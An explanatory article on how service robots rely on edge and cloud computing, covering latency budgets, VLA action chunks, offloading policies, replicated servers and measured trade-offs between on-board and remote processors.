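# How dependence on networks and information infrastructure shapes the capabilities and risks of service robots

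## Which parts of a service robot run outside the robot

A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, such as cleaning, carrying or guiding. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, hospital delivery carts, museum guides and milking machines. Many of them store some of their data or do some of their computing elsewhere. A vacuum cleaner may keep its floor plan on the manufacturer's server, and a two-armed kitchen robot may send camera images to a data centre and get its next arm movements back. These connections let a small, battery-powered machine do things that its own processor could not support. They also cause failures that a self-contained machine would not have. An arm can freeze because the Wi-Fi dropped, and a working robot can lose half its functions because a company closed a server.

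ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. A service robot is a robot, in personal or professional use, "that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". Autonomy means doing the intended task from current state and sensing, without human intervention. A robot includes its control system, the hardware and software that implement its logic, and the standard does not require that hardware to be in the robot's body. On a plain reading, a server in another country could be part of the robot. A manipulator that someone operates from a distance is only a "robotic device", so a humanoid that works autonomously at some times and under remote control at others does not fit neatly into either category.

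The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, classifies robots by their use. IFR's *Definition Service Robots 2026* separates consumer robots, which a layperson can set up and run, from professional ones, which need a trained operator. Domestic floor cleaners, lawn mowers and companion robots are consumer robots. Professional robots are used in farming, cleaning, inspection, construction, logistics, rescue and hospitality, while medical robots form a separate category. Service robots can also work in factories. The 2012 edition of the ISO vocabulary excluded industrial automation from service robotics, but the 2021 edition dropped that limit, and IFR counts mobile robots that carry goods around factories as service robots. When a wheeled platform carries an articulated arm, IFR counts the platform as a service robot and the arm as an industrial one. IFR's *Global Sales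 of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts worldwide sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 units in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

ISO and IFR differ on whether a robotaxi is a service robot. ISO lists "person transportation" among the professional tasks, so a driverless taxi fits its definition. IFR assigns passenger transport to the automotive industry and leaves it out. Later sections include robotaxis because their stoppages on public streets have been well documented by the passengers, reporters and city officials who saw them.

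### On board, at the edge, in the cloud

On-board computing is computation by processors that the robot carries. Edge computing takes place on a server near the robot, for example in the same building, and cloud computing in a distant data centre that the robot reaches over the internet. Offloading means sending a computation to an edge or cloud computer and using the answer it returns. Tahir and Parasuraman (2025) explain in *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* that answers come back sooner from the edge than from the cloud because the data travel a shorter distance. They add that many writers use "fog computing" for much the same thing. Some technical papers, including *RoboECC* (2026) and *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), also include in "edge" the chip inside the robot, which here counts as on-board computing.

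Latency is the delay between a request or observation and the result that depends on it. The network's part of this delay is usually given as round-trip time, which is how long a message takes to reach the remote computer plus how long the reply takes to come back. Jitter is variation in latency from one message to the next. A controller can allow for a constant delay of 60 milliseconds (ms), but one that varies between 20 ms and 200 ms is much harder to plan around, even if it also averages 60 ms.

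### A short history

The idea of running a robot's computation elsewhere is older than today's cloud services. *Robotics Evolution* (Sheta, Ghatasheh and colleagues, 2019) traces it through M. Inaba's "remote-brained robots" and the JSK laboratory, which began building such machines in the early 1990s. One of them, an apelike climbing robot, weighed about 2.5 kilograms with its batteries because it did not carry its computer. It sent camera images by radio to a Unix workstation, which worked out the movement and radioed it back. Next came networked robots, groups of machines that shared sensors and tasks over a common link but could use only the information within the group. In 2010 James Kuffner, then at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" for robots that hand heavy computation to remote servers and so need smaller computers on board. IEEE's *Cloud robotics* describes an influential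 survey from those years that grouped the benefits into large datasets, elastic computing power, collective learning and human help with tasks that robots do badly. Early systems offloaded jobs such as mapping and grasp planning. Today the offloaded job is often running a foundation model, a very large neural network with broad training that one company can run for many robots at once.

### One request, five functions

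Suppose someone tells a wheeled robot with two arms to clear the table. *Offload or Overload* (2026), a measurement study of mobile robots with arms, divides such work into perception, planning, navigation and manipulation, all of which rely on motor control. These functions operate on very different timescales. Carr (2026), in *TWIRL #23*, a newsletter issue on computing for robots, gives ideal times of 1 to 10 ms for reflexes, 30 to 100 ms for perception and 1 to 10 seconds for deliberation. These are one writer's targets, but several published designs have similar timings.

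The first task is perception, which means finding the plates, glasses and people and working out where the robot is. Updates come every 30 to 100 ms, or roughly 10 to 30 times a second (10 to 30 hertz, or Hz). A server in the building can keep up with this on a good network, so IEEE places perception at the edge and leaves reactive safety functions on board.

Planning turns the three words into a sequence of steps: drive to the table, stack the plates, carry them to the sink, come back for the glasses. Little goes wrong if this takes two seconds, so planning is the natural candidate for the cloud, though it can also run on the robot. Figure's *Helix*, the company's February 2025 description of its humanoid control system, describes a model for scenes and language that runs on board at 7 to 9 Hz.

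Route planning tolerates more delay than obstacle avoidance. Planning a route to the sink requires a map and can take a second or more, since the robot does it once per trip and again only if something blocks the way. The robot must react much faster to a child who runs across that route. At one metre per second, it travels ten centimetres in 100 ms and one metre during a one-second network stall. Obstacle avoidance therefore has to keep pace with perception, and the safe place to run it is on board the robot.

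Manipulation, here gripping a wine glass, requires an even tighter control loop. In visual servoing, camera images continuously steer the arm. *Edge-Based QoS-Aware Adaptive Task Placement* (2026) describes an experiment in which such a loop repeats every 20 to 50 ms and each cycle must finish within that time. The software moves one stage of the loop between the robot and an edge server as latency and processor load change.

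Motor control holds the arm steady under the weight of the plates and keeps a legged robot upright. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a layer for balance and contact that issues commands 1,000 times a second, beneath a layer that turns perception into joint targets 200 times a second. Motor control stays on board because a network round trip of 50 ms would last as long as fifty cycles of the faster layer. Figure filmed the system unloading and reloading a dishwasher, a task similar to clearing a table, in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions. The film shows the layers working together once but includes no success rate.

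| Function | Its part in "clear the table" | Usual update rate | Delay it tolerates | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find dishes, people and the robot's own position | About 10–30 Hz | 30–100 ms | On board or edge |
| Planning | Order the steps | Every 1–10 s; 7–9 Hz in Helix | Seconds | Cloud, edge or on board |
| Navigation: route | Choose the way to the sink | Once per trip, again if blocked | Seconds | Any of the three |
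| Navigation: obstacles | Avoid people and chairs | In step with perception | About 100 ms at walking pace or below | On board, sometimes edge |
| Manipulation | Grip, lift and set down | 20–50 Hz in visual servoing; 200 Hz in Helix | 20–50 ms; around 250 ms with action chunks | On board or edge; cloud with action chunks |
| Motor control | Balance, joint position, grip force | Up to 1,000 Hz | 1–10 ms | On board |

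The two navigation rows are inferences from the perception figures and the robot's speed. The other rows follow the designs and targets above, except the one on action chunks, which needs an explanation.

### VLA models and action chunks

In the newest robots, perception and manipulation are less clearly separate functions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, so one computation covers most of both. *RoboECC* describes the usual design: a vision encoder processes the images, a language model combines them with the instruction, and a last component converts the result into movement commands. According to the same paper, real-time control requires more than 30 Hz, but an unoptimised VLA model reaches only 3 to 5 Hz.

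Action chunks, which are short sequences of future movements that a VLA model produces in one computation, bridge most of that gap. The robot works through one chunk while the model computes the next. In a simulated task in *VLA-ULAP* (2026), the robot acts 20 times a second, so each movement lasts 50 ms. The model, π0.5, returns ten movements per request, and the robot executes five of them before switching to a new chunk. A request takes 147.5 ms, or about three movements. The robot therefore sends its request early, continues on the old chunk for three steps, and skips the first three movements of the new chunk because the time for them has passed. That leaves seven movements, two more than it needs, so the reply could take up to five steps, or 250 ms, before the arm ran out of movements.

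A robot needs a buffer and careful programming to keep moving while it waits for a server's reply. In the system that *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes, one thread sends images to the server while another issues single commands at the control rate, so a slow reply does not delay the motor commands.

Chunks keep the arm moving, but they don't make its information more current. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that an answer from the cloud describes the scene at the moment the camera captured it. If a guest has picked up a glass since then, the robot's hand closes where the glass was. For any such robot, it is useful to know both how often it moves and the age of the image it acts on. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its VLA model, gives both figures. The robot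 receives commands at 50 Hz, and about 250 ms pass between an observation and the resulting chunk, which is enough time for about a dozen commands.

Processing on and off the robot can leave little time for the network. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) allows 100 ms per control cycle for a two-armed robot that runs ten cycles a second. The VLA model, on a graphics processor in the cloud, takes 70 to 80 ms of that. Moving the images through ROS, the software framework that many robots share, typically adds 6 to 18 ms, compared with 1.5 to 3 ms for the camera maker's own software. That leaves 2 to 24 ms for the network with ROS, or 17 to 28.5 ms with the camera maker's software. These limits are achievable with a server in the building but not with a data centre on another continent.

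The same survey assumes that such a model has to run in the cloud because on-board hardware is too slow and has too little memory. This is no longer true for models of this size: *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) gives a time of about 53 ms for one pass of the VLA model π0 on Jetson Thor, a chip for use inside robots. For larger models, *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Potts, 2026) presents Microsoft Research findings that favour offloading. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* describes a common compromise, with a large model on a server and a compressed model on the robot for urgent tasks.

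### Five things a robot may need from outside

The technical literature focuses mostly on computing power, but service robots also depend on accounts, updates and subscriptions. This is unsurprising if robots are a form of information technology, as the ethicists Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est hold. It is useful to distinguish these dependencies because a robot can lose one and keep the rest.

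- Computing power. Gemini Robotics keeps its large model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot's own computer. The decoder smooths over the wait for the large model, but it depends on that model for its input.
- Data, such as maps and models of objects. RoboEarth was a shared knowledge database for robots, and Tahir and Parasuraman describe how the cloud platform Rapyuta gave robots access to it. A robot could then make use of something that another robot had learned.
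- Human help. In teleoperation a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. In remote assistance the person answers a question or approves a step, and the robot moves itself. Full-size humanoids are the current example: IFR counts about 7,000 sold in 2025 and reports that most of their applications are specialised and often require teleoperation. The need will probably last a while. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that ranks robots by how much human attention they require, found no evidence of robots working unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.
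- Permission, in the form of an account, a licence or a contract. Under "robot as a service" the customer pays for the use of a robot instead of buying it. According to IFR, this is already the dominant business model in the United States for transport and logistics robots. The right to use such a robot ends with the contract, however healthy the machine.
- Maintenance, above all software updates. Tahir and Parasuraman describe a scheme for household robots in which the cloud trains the models and regularly pushes new versions to a gateway in the home, where the robots pick them up.

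These needs differ in how soon their loss affects the robot. An arm that depends on remote computing may stop within a second of losing it, while a robot that misses its updates for a month will probably work as before, with whatever faults and security holes the updates would have fixed.

### Five ways a connection can fail the robot

The simplest failure is delay, when an answer arrives too late for the movement that depended on it. Jitter, or variation in delay, can make a link miss an important deadline even if its average delay is low. Loss means that no answer arrives at all, whether a single message disappears or the internet is down for a day. The robot's fallback is what it then does by itself. IEEE mentions one kind, a weaker model that stays on the robot and takes over when the network is bad.

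Wrong data is harder to notice because the connection seems to work. A floor plan may arrive on time but show the kitchen as it was before the owner moved the table, or an update may be meant for a different version of the gripper. IEEE points out that once a whole fleet of robots acts on a model they did not train, someone has to track which version each robot has and where it came from. Delay can also make data wrong, since the table may have moved after the picture was taken.

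Hostile control means that an outsider sends the robot commands, or blocks or alters its owner's commands. Offloading puts the network link in the control path, so anyone who can write to the link may be able to move the robot's arm.

The last failure is withdrawal by the supplier, which may close a server, end support for an old model, cancel an account or go bankrupt. The robot may be unable to distinguish this from an outage, but unlike in an outage, nobody is working to restore the service. Better radio equipment or a second internet line would not restore it.

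Each kind of failure affects some of these needs more than others. Delay does the most damage to remote computing and teleoperation and hardly matters to an overnight update. A lost connection may not affect a robot's permission to operate if it checks its licence once a month, but may disable the robot at once if it checks at every start. Withdrawal of service has the widest reach, since a single company often supplies the computing, maps, remote operators, account and updates, and can end them all on the same day.

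## What mathematical models say about delay and backup servers

A robot usually keeps moving while it waits for an answer. If it travels at speed v and takes time t to react to a new observation, it covers a distance of v × t before it reacts. At 1 m/s, an extra 200 ms of delay adds 20 cm to that distance.

Braking adds v²/2a to the distance travelled during the delay, where a is the deceleration. Suppose a delivery cart detects a box 50 cm ahead and can brake at 2 m/s². With a reaction time of 100 ms, it can stop before the box from speeds up to 1.23 m/s. With 300 ms, the limit is 0.94 m/s. A known delay therefore need not cause collisions, because the designer can lower the cart's top speed, in this case by about a quarter. The gap closes faster when the obstacle is a person approaching the cart. If the person walks at 1.4 m/s and the cart moves at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 48 cm in 200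 ms.

The delay in this sum should be the longest the robot must tolerate, since an average hides the rare slow replies. If a controller sends a server ten requests a second and one reply in a hundred is late, it gets a late reply about every ten seconds. Engineers therefore often report 99th-percentile latency (P99), the time within which 99 out of 100 replies arrive. Wireless links tend to have a high P99 because lost messages have to be sent again. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) proposes a way to predict this delay for ROS 2, the current version of the ROS framework. As a simplified example, if a link loses one attempt in ten at random, the average message needs about 1.1 attempts, but one message in a hundred needs at least three.

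Speed times delay also limits how far a robot can travel on one instruction. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that drives to a waypoint chosen by a cloud model and requests the next one on the way. Ignoring safety margins, the robot can travel at most D − v × T before sending that request if it is to avoid stopping, where D is how far ahead the model can plan from one camera view, v is the robot's speed, and T is the time for upload, computation and reply. The paper's simulated robot moves at 0.22 m/s and the model takes about six seconds, so the robot covers 1.3 m during the computation. With D at 5 m, it can travel about 3.7 m before sending its next request. A robot moving at 1 m/s would cover 6 m during the same computation, which is more than D, so it would have to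 stop and wait at every waypoint.

### Deciding when to ask

Since remote answers take time and congest the network, a robot may do better to ask only when it expects to gain from the answer. In *Network Offloading Policies for Cloud Robotics*, Chinchali, Sharma and colleagues (2019) formalized this choice as a decision problem. An 18-megabyte vision model scored 18 on a standard object-detection test, compared with 45.2 for a 1.6-gigabyte model, but sending everything to the larger model was impractical. When they streamed data from one laser scanner over an otherwise idle Wi-Fi network, the robot's computer sent 33.3 megabits per second and the server received 16.4. They attributed the loss to ROS because the Wi-Fi link behaved normally. With several scanners, the network failed before they could take proper measurements.

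Chinchali and colleagues model offloading as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each one brings a reward and changes the situation for the next. The robot receives a new input, such as a video frame, at every step. The state consists of a few features of that input, the last answers from the on-board model and from the cloud, the age of both answers, the number of cloud queries left and the time left. The limit on queries stands for the robot's fair share of the network. At each step there are four possible actions, and in their face-recognition test each has a price:

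| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reuse the last on-board answer | 0 |
| Reuse the last cloud answer | 0 |
| Run the on-board model on the new frame | 0.4 |
| Send the new frame to the cloud | 8 |

The reward at each step is −α × error − β × cost, where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The paper gives α as 1 and β as 7. With those weights, one cloud query would carry the same penalty as 56 mistakes and would never be worthwhile, so the two numbers are probably swapped in print. The trade-off makes sense with α at 7 and β at 1. Suppose a stranger stays in view for seven frames and the on-board model gets the name wrong each time. The mistakes subtract 49 from the reward, and running the model subtracts another 0.4. One cloud query subtracts 8, and the robot can reuse the answer for the other six frames with no further penalty. If the stranger will leave after one more frame,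 the query carries a larger penalty than the mistake, so the robot should accept the mistake.

A robot cannot know in advance who is a stranger or how long anyone will stay. Chinchali and colleagues therefore trained a neural network by trial and error, over a million simulated episodes of 80 frames each, to choose among the four actions. They compared it with choosing at random, always using the on-board model, querying the cloud at regular intervals, and querying it whenever the on-board model's confidence was low. In simulation, the learned policy's median reward was at least 2.6 times better than that of any of these rules, and 0.70 times that of an ideal policy with perfect foresight. It was also more accurate than querying the cloud at regular intervals, because that rule had to reuse old answers between its limited queries. The simulated cloud stood in for a human expert who was always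 right.

The margins were smaller on real video. The researchers ran the policy on a small robot computer, with nine volunteers in front of the camera and a larger face-recognition model on the server. The policy's reward was 1.6 times that of the on-board model alone, 1.35 times that of the cloud-only rule, and 1.1 to 1.5 times that of the confidence rule, depending on the threshold. The confidence rule therefore came close when its threshold was well chosen. All these ratios depend on penalties that the researchers set by hand.

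Chinchali and colleagues point out two limitations of their model. It treats delay as a penalty, so enough accuracy can make up for any delay, but a safety-critical robot needs a hard limit. It also assumes that the robot's choices don't affect what the camera sees next, which is untrue of a robot that moves.

Later work examines the causes of delay more closely. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) trains a neural network to decide whether to query an edge server when the robot has only partial information about traffic on a shared link. In *Beyond Link Quality*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) also consider how many other clients the server has and whether the robot's 5G modem has entered power saving, neither of which can be determined from signal strength. On their private 5G network, the server's median time to answer a question about an image rose from 0.83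 seconds with no other clients to 10.1 seconds with ten. For such questions, the on-board model became the better choice when the server was busy, but never because the signal was weak.

An idle modem needs about a third of a second to reconnect, and Shin and colleagues prove that this delay can keep a short-sighted policy from ever offloading. Their model measures penalties in units of the energy that the robot would use to do the job on board. For body-pose recognition, each offloaded frame reduces the total penalty by 0.26 units, but the first one after an idle spell adds 14.1 units, mostly because it misses its deadline. A policy that plans only one frame ahead therefore keeps the work on board forever. One that plans at least 54 frames ahead, less than four seconds of video, will offload.

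Shin and colleagues tested a learned policy against an older method that observes only the network link. In simulation with a busy server, 23.6% of answers were late with the learned policy, compared with 40.4% with the older method. On a real robot computer at full power, the share fell from 47.1% to 1.4%, because the on-board model was fast enough to take over. In two lower-power modes, the on-board model missed every deadline, and about half the answers were still late. A simple rule that kept work on board when the server had more than a certain number of clients did about as well as the learned policy, after being tuned by hand for each task and power mode. Shin and colleagues conclude that the policy's advantage over the older method came from the information it received, not from the learning itself. Information about the server's load, which the learned policy and the simple rule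 both received exactly and without delay, mainly saved energy. A version of the policy trained without it still had at most 26.4% late answers in simulation, but used about a quarter more energy because, at full power, it stayed on board even when the server was idle. The on-board model was also less accurate than the server's larger model, misjudging whether the way ahead was safe in 9 to 11% of cases, compared with about 5%.

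### Why one cheap server cannot guarantee a deadline

These policies choose between the robot and one server. The other approach uses several servers. *FogROS2-PLR* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2024) justifies it with what the paper calls the LSC theorem, which states that a system cannot have latency reliability, a singleton server and commodity hardware all at once. Latency reliability means that answers arrive before a deadline with at least a required probability, such as 99.9% within 200 ms. A singleton server means that the service runs in only one place. Commodity hardware means ordinary rented computers and networks, which have no timing guarantees.

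Let p be the probability that one ordinary server, together with the link to it, misses the deadline. With no timing guarantee, p is greater than zero. If the robot has no other server, its chance of getting no timely answer is also p, and no programming on the robot can raise the share of deadlines the server meets above 1 − p. A designer who needs better than that can either buy hardware and links with guaranteed timing, which gives up the commodity condition, or use n servers, which gives up the singleton condition. If the servers' misses are independent, the robot gets no timely answer only when all n miss at once, which has probability pⁿ. If p is 1%, that probability is one in ten thousand with two servers and one in a million with three.

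The theorem follows easily from its definitions. It matters only when the target is stricter than what one server already achieves. For example, a server that meets 99% of its deadlines is good enough for a robot that needs 95%. The theorem's most useful part in practice is the independence condition, which helps a designer decide what to spend money on.

The system that Chen and colleagues built from it, also called FogROS2-PLR (for "probabilistic latency reliability"), duplicates the network link as well as the server. The robot sends each request through several network interfaces, such as Wi-Fi and 5G, to several servers and uses the first response. The software finds interfaces that the robot would not use by default, and matches interfaces to servers to minimise the chance of a missed deadline. The researchers tested it on a 50-mile drive with two 5G providers. Service stayed smooth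 when one provider had poor coverage or was handing the connection from one mast to the next, and P99 latency was up to 3.7 times lower than with one provider. They also tested it on a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, as it followed a person indoors. Although Wi-Fi and 5G both had full coverage there, using them together cut mean latency by 36% and P99 latency by 33%.

### First answer wins

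A companion system, *FogROS2-FT* (Chen, Hari and colleagues, 2024), copies only the servers. A small program on the robot intercepts each request and sends identical copies to servers in different data centres. Each request carries a unique number. The program passes on the first answer, marks the number as answered, and discards later answers to the same request. The robot's own software needs no changes and works as if there were only one server.

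This works for stateless services, such as finding a cup in a picture, which need only the current request to produce an answer. Building a map is not stateless because each answer depends on everything the server has received so far, and two copies of the server could end up with different maps.

Copies also make it possible to use "spot" machines, spare computers that cloud companies rent out at up to 90% off but can take back at any time. Chen and colleagues estimate the share of time that one machine is unavailable as recovery time / (running time + recovery time). If the company reclaims a machine every 15 hours and a replacement takes 20 minutes to start, that is about 2.2%. Two independent machines are both unavailable 2.2% × 2.2% of the time, or just under 0.05%. To find how many machines a given target requires, one divides the logarithm of the target by the logarithm of one machine's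 failure probability and rounds up. (The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would give one machine here instead of two.)

The largest improvement in the tests was in motion planning, where P99 latency fell by a factor of 5.53 in one of three simulated scenes and by 1.42 in another. This improvement didn't depend on servers failing. The planner searches for a path partly at random and sometimes takes unusually long, but two planners running at once are rarely both slow. Average latency fell by a factor of 1.22 at most. With 100 trials per setting, P99 depends on the slowest one or two runs, so the 5.53 figure is rough.

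The vision tests did include faults. When the researchers added 100 ms of delay to the servers in one region, running a copy elsewhere made object detection 2.1 times faster on average and 3.9 times faster at P99, though the abstract gives a P99 improvement of only 2.0. On a good network the copy made no difference. Image segmentation, which divides a picture into objects, was 1.3 times faster at P99 with a copy in normal use, and nearly 2 times faster when another client was competing for the same processor. In the last test, a real robot arm repeatedly moved a plastic CD player across a table while the researchers shut down first one server and later the other. The arm kept working each time, using the remaining server. Two spot machines cost less than one regular machine in every test, at best by a factor of about 2.1.

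FogROS2-FT can spread its copies over several cloud companies, but in all these tests both servers belonged to Amazon, one in California and one in Oregon. The paper mentions an Amazon outage that affected iRobot's products. If Amazon's service had failed in both regions during the tests, the second server would not have helped.

### What later work has added

On the project page for FogROS2-FT, Chen and colleagues propose combining its replicated computers with FogROS2-PLR's replicated links. Liu and colleagues cite both systems and observe that neither decides where the robot should be when it sends its request. Sending extra copies of a request does not help in a corridor without Wi-Fi. Their robot uses a map of signal strength to pick a spot with good reception for its next request, early enough that the answer arrives before the robot reaches its waypoint.

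In simulated runs through an office building with areas of weak signal, this robot finished 162 of 165 trips. A robot that asked for a new waypoint every ten seconds finished 149, and one that stopped at each waypoint to ask finished 60. When the researchers stopped the robot from choosing where to make its requests but changed nothing else, the share of failed requests rose from under 1% to between 14% and 19%. However, the planner and the simulated radio used the same fixed map, so the robot always knew where the signal was weak. In a real building, people, doors and other traffic would change those areas.

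Prediction is another way to hide delay. In *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026), a cloud server forecasts how the task will go and sends the robot short stretches of movement before the robot requests them. An onboard check limits how far the movement may stray from the forecast. The system has so far run only in simulation. One central model makes the forecasts for the whole fleet, so any error in it could reach every robot.

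### Where replication stops helping

Failure probabilities can be multiplied only when the failures are independent. If each of two servers independently misses a deadline 1% of the time, both miss it 0.01% of the time. If a fault that disables both, such as a broken internet line, also occurs 0.5% of the time, the robot goes without an answer during that 0.5% and during 0.01% of the remaining 99.5%. The total is about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as much as before.

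A fault like this, which disables several robots or several backups at once, is a common-cause failure. Further servers have almost no effect on it:

| Backup | Missed deadlines, independent faults only | With a shared fault 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 1% | 1.50% |
| Two servers | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| Three servers | 0.0001% | 0.50% |
| Two servers and a weak on-board model | 0.001% | 0.05% |

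The on-board model in the last row misses 10% of its deadlines, ten times as many as a server. Adding it still helps far more than adding a third server, because it keeps working when the internet line is down. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2017) built this kind of backup in *Cloudroid*. Their software scores the cloud service, raising the score after each timely answer and halving it after each late one. When the score falls below a threshold, the robot starts its own copy of the program, keeps querying the cloud, and uses whichever answer comes first. A bug in the program would affect both copies.

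A shared fault also changes how the misses are spread over time. Over an eight-hour shift with one request per second, two independent servers leave the robot without an answer about three times, probably hours apart. A robot with a buffer of movements might not even pause. The shared fault adds 144 seconds without an answer, which may well come all at once.

Designers can easily reintroduce a shared fault without noticing. For robots with a slow connection, FogROS2-FT offers a gateway, a single computer that receives each request once and forwards copies to the servers. This saves bandwidth but makes every copy depend on the gateway. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the link between robot and cloud, which FogROS2-PLR addresses with a second network interface. Even if the two interfaces use different mobile providers, both providers may rent space on the same mast.

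Robots that share a server also stop together when it fails. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, 2026) describes a server with four graphics processors that ran VLA models for up to 64 robots and met 98% of their deadlines. Suppose each such server is down 0.1% of the time. If 64 robots each had their own server and the servers failed independently, at least one robot would be idle about 6% of the time, but the whole fleet would practically never stop at once. If all 64 shared one server, the whole fleet would be stopped 0.1% of the time. The average robot loses the same number of hours either way, but the difference matters greatly in a hospital corridor or on a city street, as stoppages of robotaxi fleets have shown.

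In all of these models, a failure is an answer that arrives late or never. They don't cover bad software updates, which can make servers answer promptly but wrongly. A system that accepts the first answer would then pass on the error, and the answer would still count as on time in the model. Waiting for several answers and taking a majority vote would catch an error from one corrupted server, but it would add delay and would not catch a bad update that had reached all of them.

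The mathematics fits the supplier's decisions even less well. A server's failure rate over the past year helps predict its failures next year, but not whether the company will drop the product. When the company does, every copy under the same account stops at once. The FogROS2-FT formula for unavailability also assumes that someone restarts the machine. If nobody does, recovery time grows without limit and the probability of failure approaches 1, however many copies the customer had.

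## Measurements of on-board and remote computing

Whether offloading is worthwhile depends on how long a processor needs for a job, how much power it draws, and how much of a wireless link's capacity the robot's cameras use. The formulas above take these quantities as given. Sara Pohland of UC Berkeley and six researchers at Microsoft measured them for *Offload or Overload*, comparing processors small enough to fit on a robot with servers in the same building and a rented machine in a data centre.

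### Three robots and six processors

The three robots vary widely in price. The one-armed Stretch 3 costs $25,000 and carries batteries of about 216 watt-hours. The TurtleBot 4 costs $2,000 and is a small wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner but no arm. The third is a pair of SO-101 arms, which cost about $300 each. The researchers fixed the arms in place, with a camera on each arm and another overhead on a tripod.

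All six processors came from Nvidia. Three were Jetson boards, made for use inside robots: the Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the AGX Orin with 32 GB and the Thor with 128 GB. The edge computers were a server with an L4 graphics processor (24 GB) and a DGX Spark workstation (128 GB). The cloud machine, on Microsoft's Azure service, had an A100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB. The robots connected to the edge computers over Wi-Fi 6 or a private 5G network, and a wired connection linked the edge to the cloud.

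The researchers chose five jobs and ran each one twenty times:

| Job | Robot | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Build a map that includes the names of objects | TurtleBot 4 | VLMaps |
| Check whether the laboratory door is open | Stretch 3 | GraphEQA |
| Turn a corner and avoid an obstacle hidden behind it | TurtleBot 4 | RTAB-Map and nvblox |
| Pass a tape from one arm to the other and put it in a box within 70 seconds | Two SO-101 arms | π0.5, a VLA model |
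| Pick up a frying pan | Simulation with recorded video | DreamZero |

DreamZero is a "world action model", which predicts future video frames along with the robot's movements. In the main comparison, the round trip to the A100 took less than 15 ms, which is a best case for the cloud because many robots are much further from a data centre.

### The case for offloading

Memory is the first limit on running everything on board. Obstacle avoidance needs only about 2 GB, but DreamZero needs more than 120 GB. Without DreamZero, the other four jobs and the operating system together need about 50 GB. The AGX Orin cannot hold all of that at once, and each model swap would take many seconds. The Thor has more than twice the 50 GB needed.

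When a job fit on the smaller boards, they were usually slower than the A100. The Thor took 59% longer than the A100 to turn 30 seconds of video into a map, and the AGX Orin took nearly five times as long. Checking the door took a little over five minutes with the A100, six with the Thor and eight and a half with the AGX Orin. An extra minute may not matter for checking a door, but slow mapping is a bigger drawback, at least where people keep moving things, because the map will be out of date.

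In the test with the hidden obstacle, the robot succeeded in every run with every processor except the Orin Nano, with which it succeeded in 14 of 20. The Nano updated its map about as quickly as the others on average, but its slowest updates took up to half a second, and in the failed runs it registered the obstacle too late. Rare slow updates also caused the failures here, even though no network was involved.

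The handover is the strongest evidence for offloading. π0.5 produced 50 movements in each chunk, and the arms carried out 20 of them before switching to the next chunk.

| Processor | Time to compute a chunk | Successful handovers | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin, on board | 440 ms | 6 of 20 | 42 seconds |
| Jetson Thor, on board | 144 ms | 16 of 20 | 34 seconds |
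| A100, in the cloud | 60 ms | 16 of 20 | 34 seconds |

With the AGX Orin, the arms ran out of movements before the next chunk was ready, so they stopped and started. Most of the failures happened while an arm was picking up the tape or passing it over, when an error of a few centimetres is enough to drop it. The slower board almost certainly reduced performance, because a gap as wide as 16 against 6 would occur by chance less than once in 200 such comparisons.

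Offloading also saves battery power. The researchers measured the consumption of each Jetson board with a metered plug and then calculated how long a Stretch 3 robot would run. Its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. If the on-board computer were a Raspberry Pi 5, which draws about 6 watts, and it only passed data to a server, the robot's 216 watt-hours of battery capacity would last six hours. A large on-board processor would drain the batteries up to 160% faster, in about 2.3 hours. The researchers did not run a battery down to check. If the sensors and motors draw more than 30 watts in real work, offloading saves a smaller share of the total power.

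The case for remote computing is stronger for larger models. DreamZero took 6.2 seconds per answer on the A100 and 19.3 seconds on the Thor, but it needs to answer in under a second. Reaching that speed currently takes a server with two of Nvidia's much more powerful GB200 processors. For now, a robot that depends on such a model will need a remote computer more powerful than a single rented A100.

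### What the link costs

The handover used three cameras, each sending 30 images a second. Without any loss of quality, their video used about 100 megabits per second (Mbps) of uplink, the direction from robot to server. A few tens of such robots could fill a local network. When the researchers compressed the video to 12 Mbps and to 6.5 Mbps, the arms failed more often. They reported that compression reduced accuracy by nearly 20% in the worst cases, for both the handover and mapping.

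The mapping results show which kind of compression does the most damage. At full quality, VLMaps identified 59 different objects. The researchers then reduced the size of the images or sent fewer of them, and counted how many of those 59 the software still found:

| Image size in pixels | Images per second | Uplink in Mbps | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480 | 15 | 20.3 | 59 (reference) |
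| 640 × 480 | 5 | 7.2 | 53 |
| 320 × 240 | 15 | 5.4 | 50 |
| 160 × 120 | 15 | 1.7 | 48 |
| 640 × 480 | 1 | 1.8 | 42 |

The last two rows use almost the same bandwidth, but sending many small images preserved six more objects than sending a few large ones. A designer with a very poor link should therefore probably reduce the image size before the frame rate. The counts measure agreement with the full-quality map, which may itself contain mistakes.

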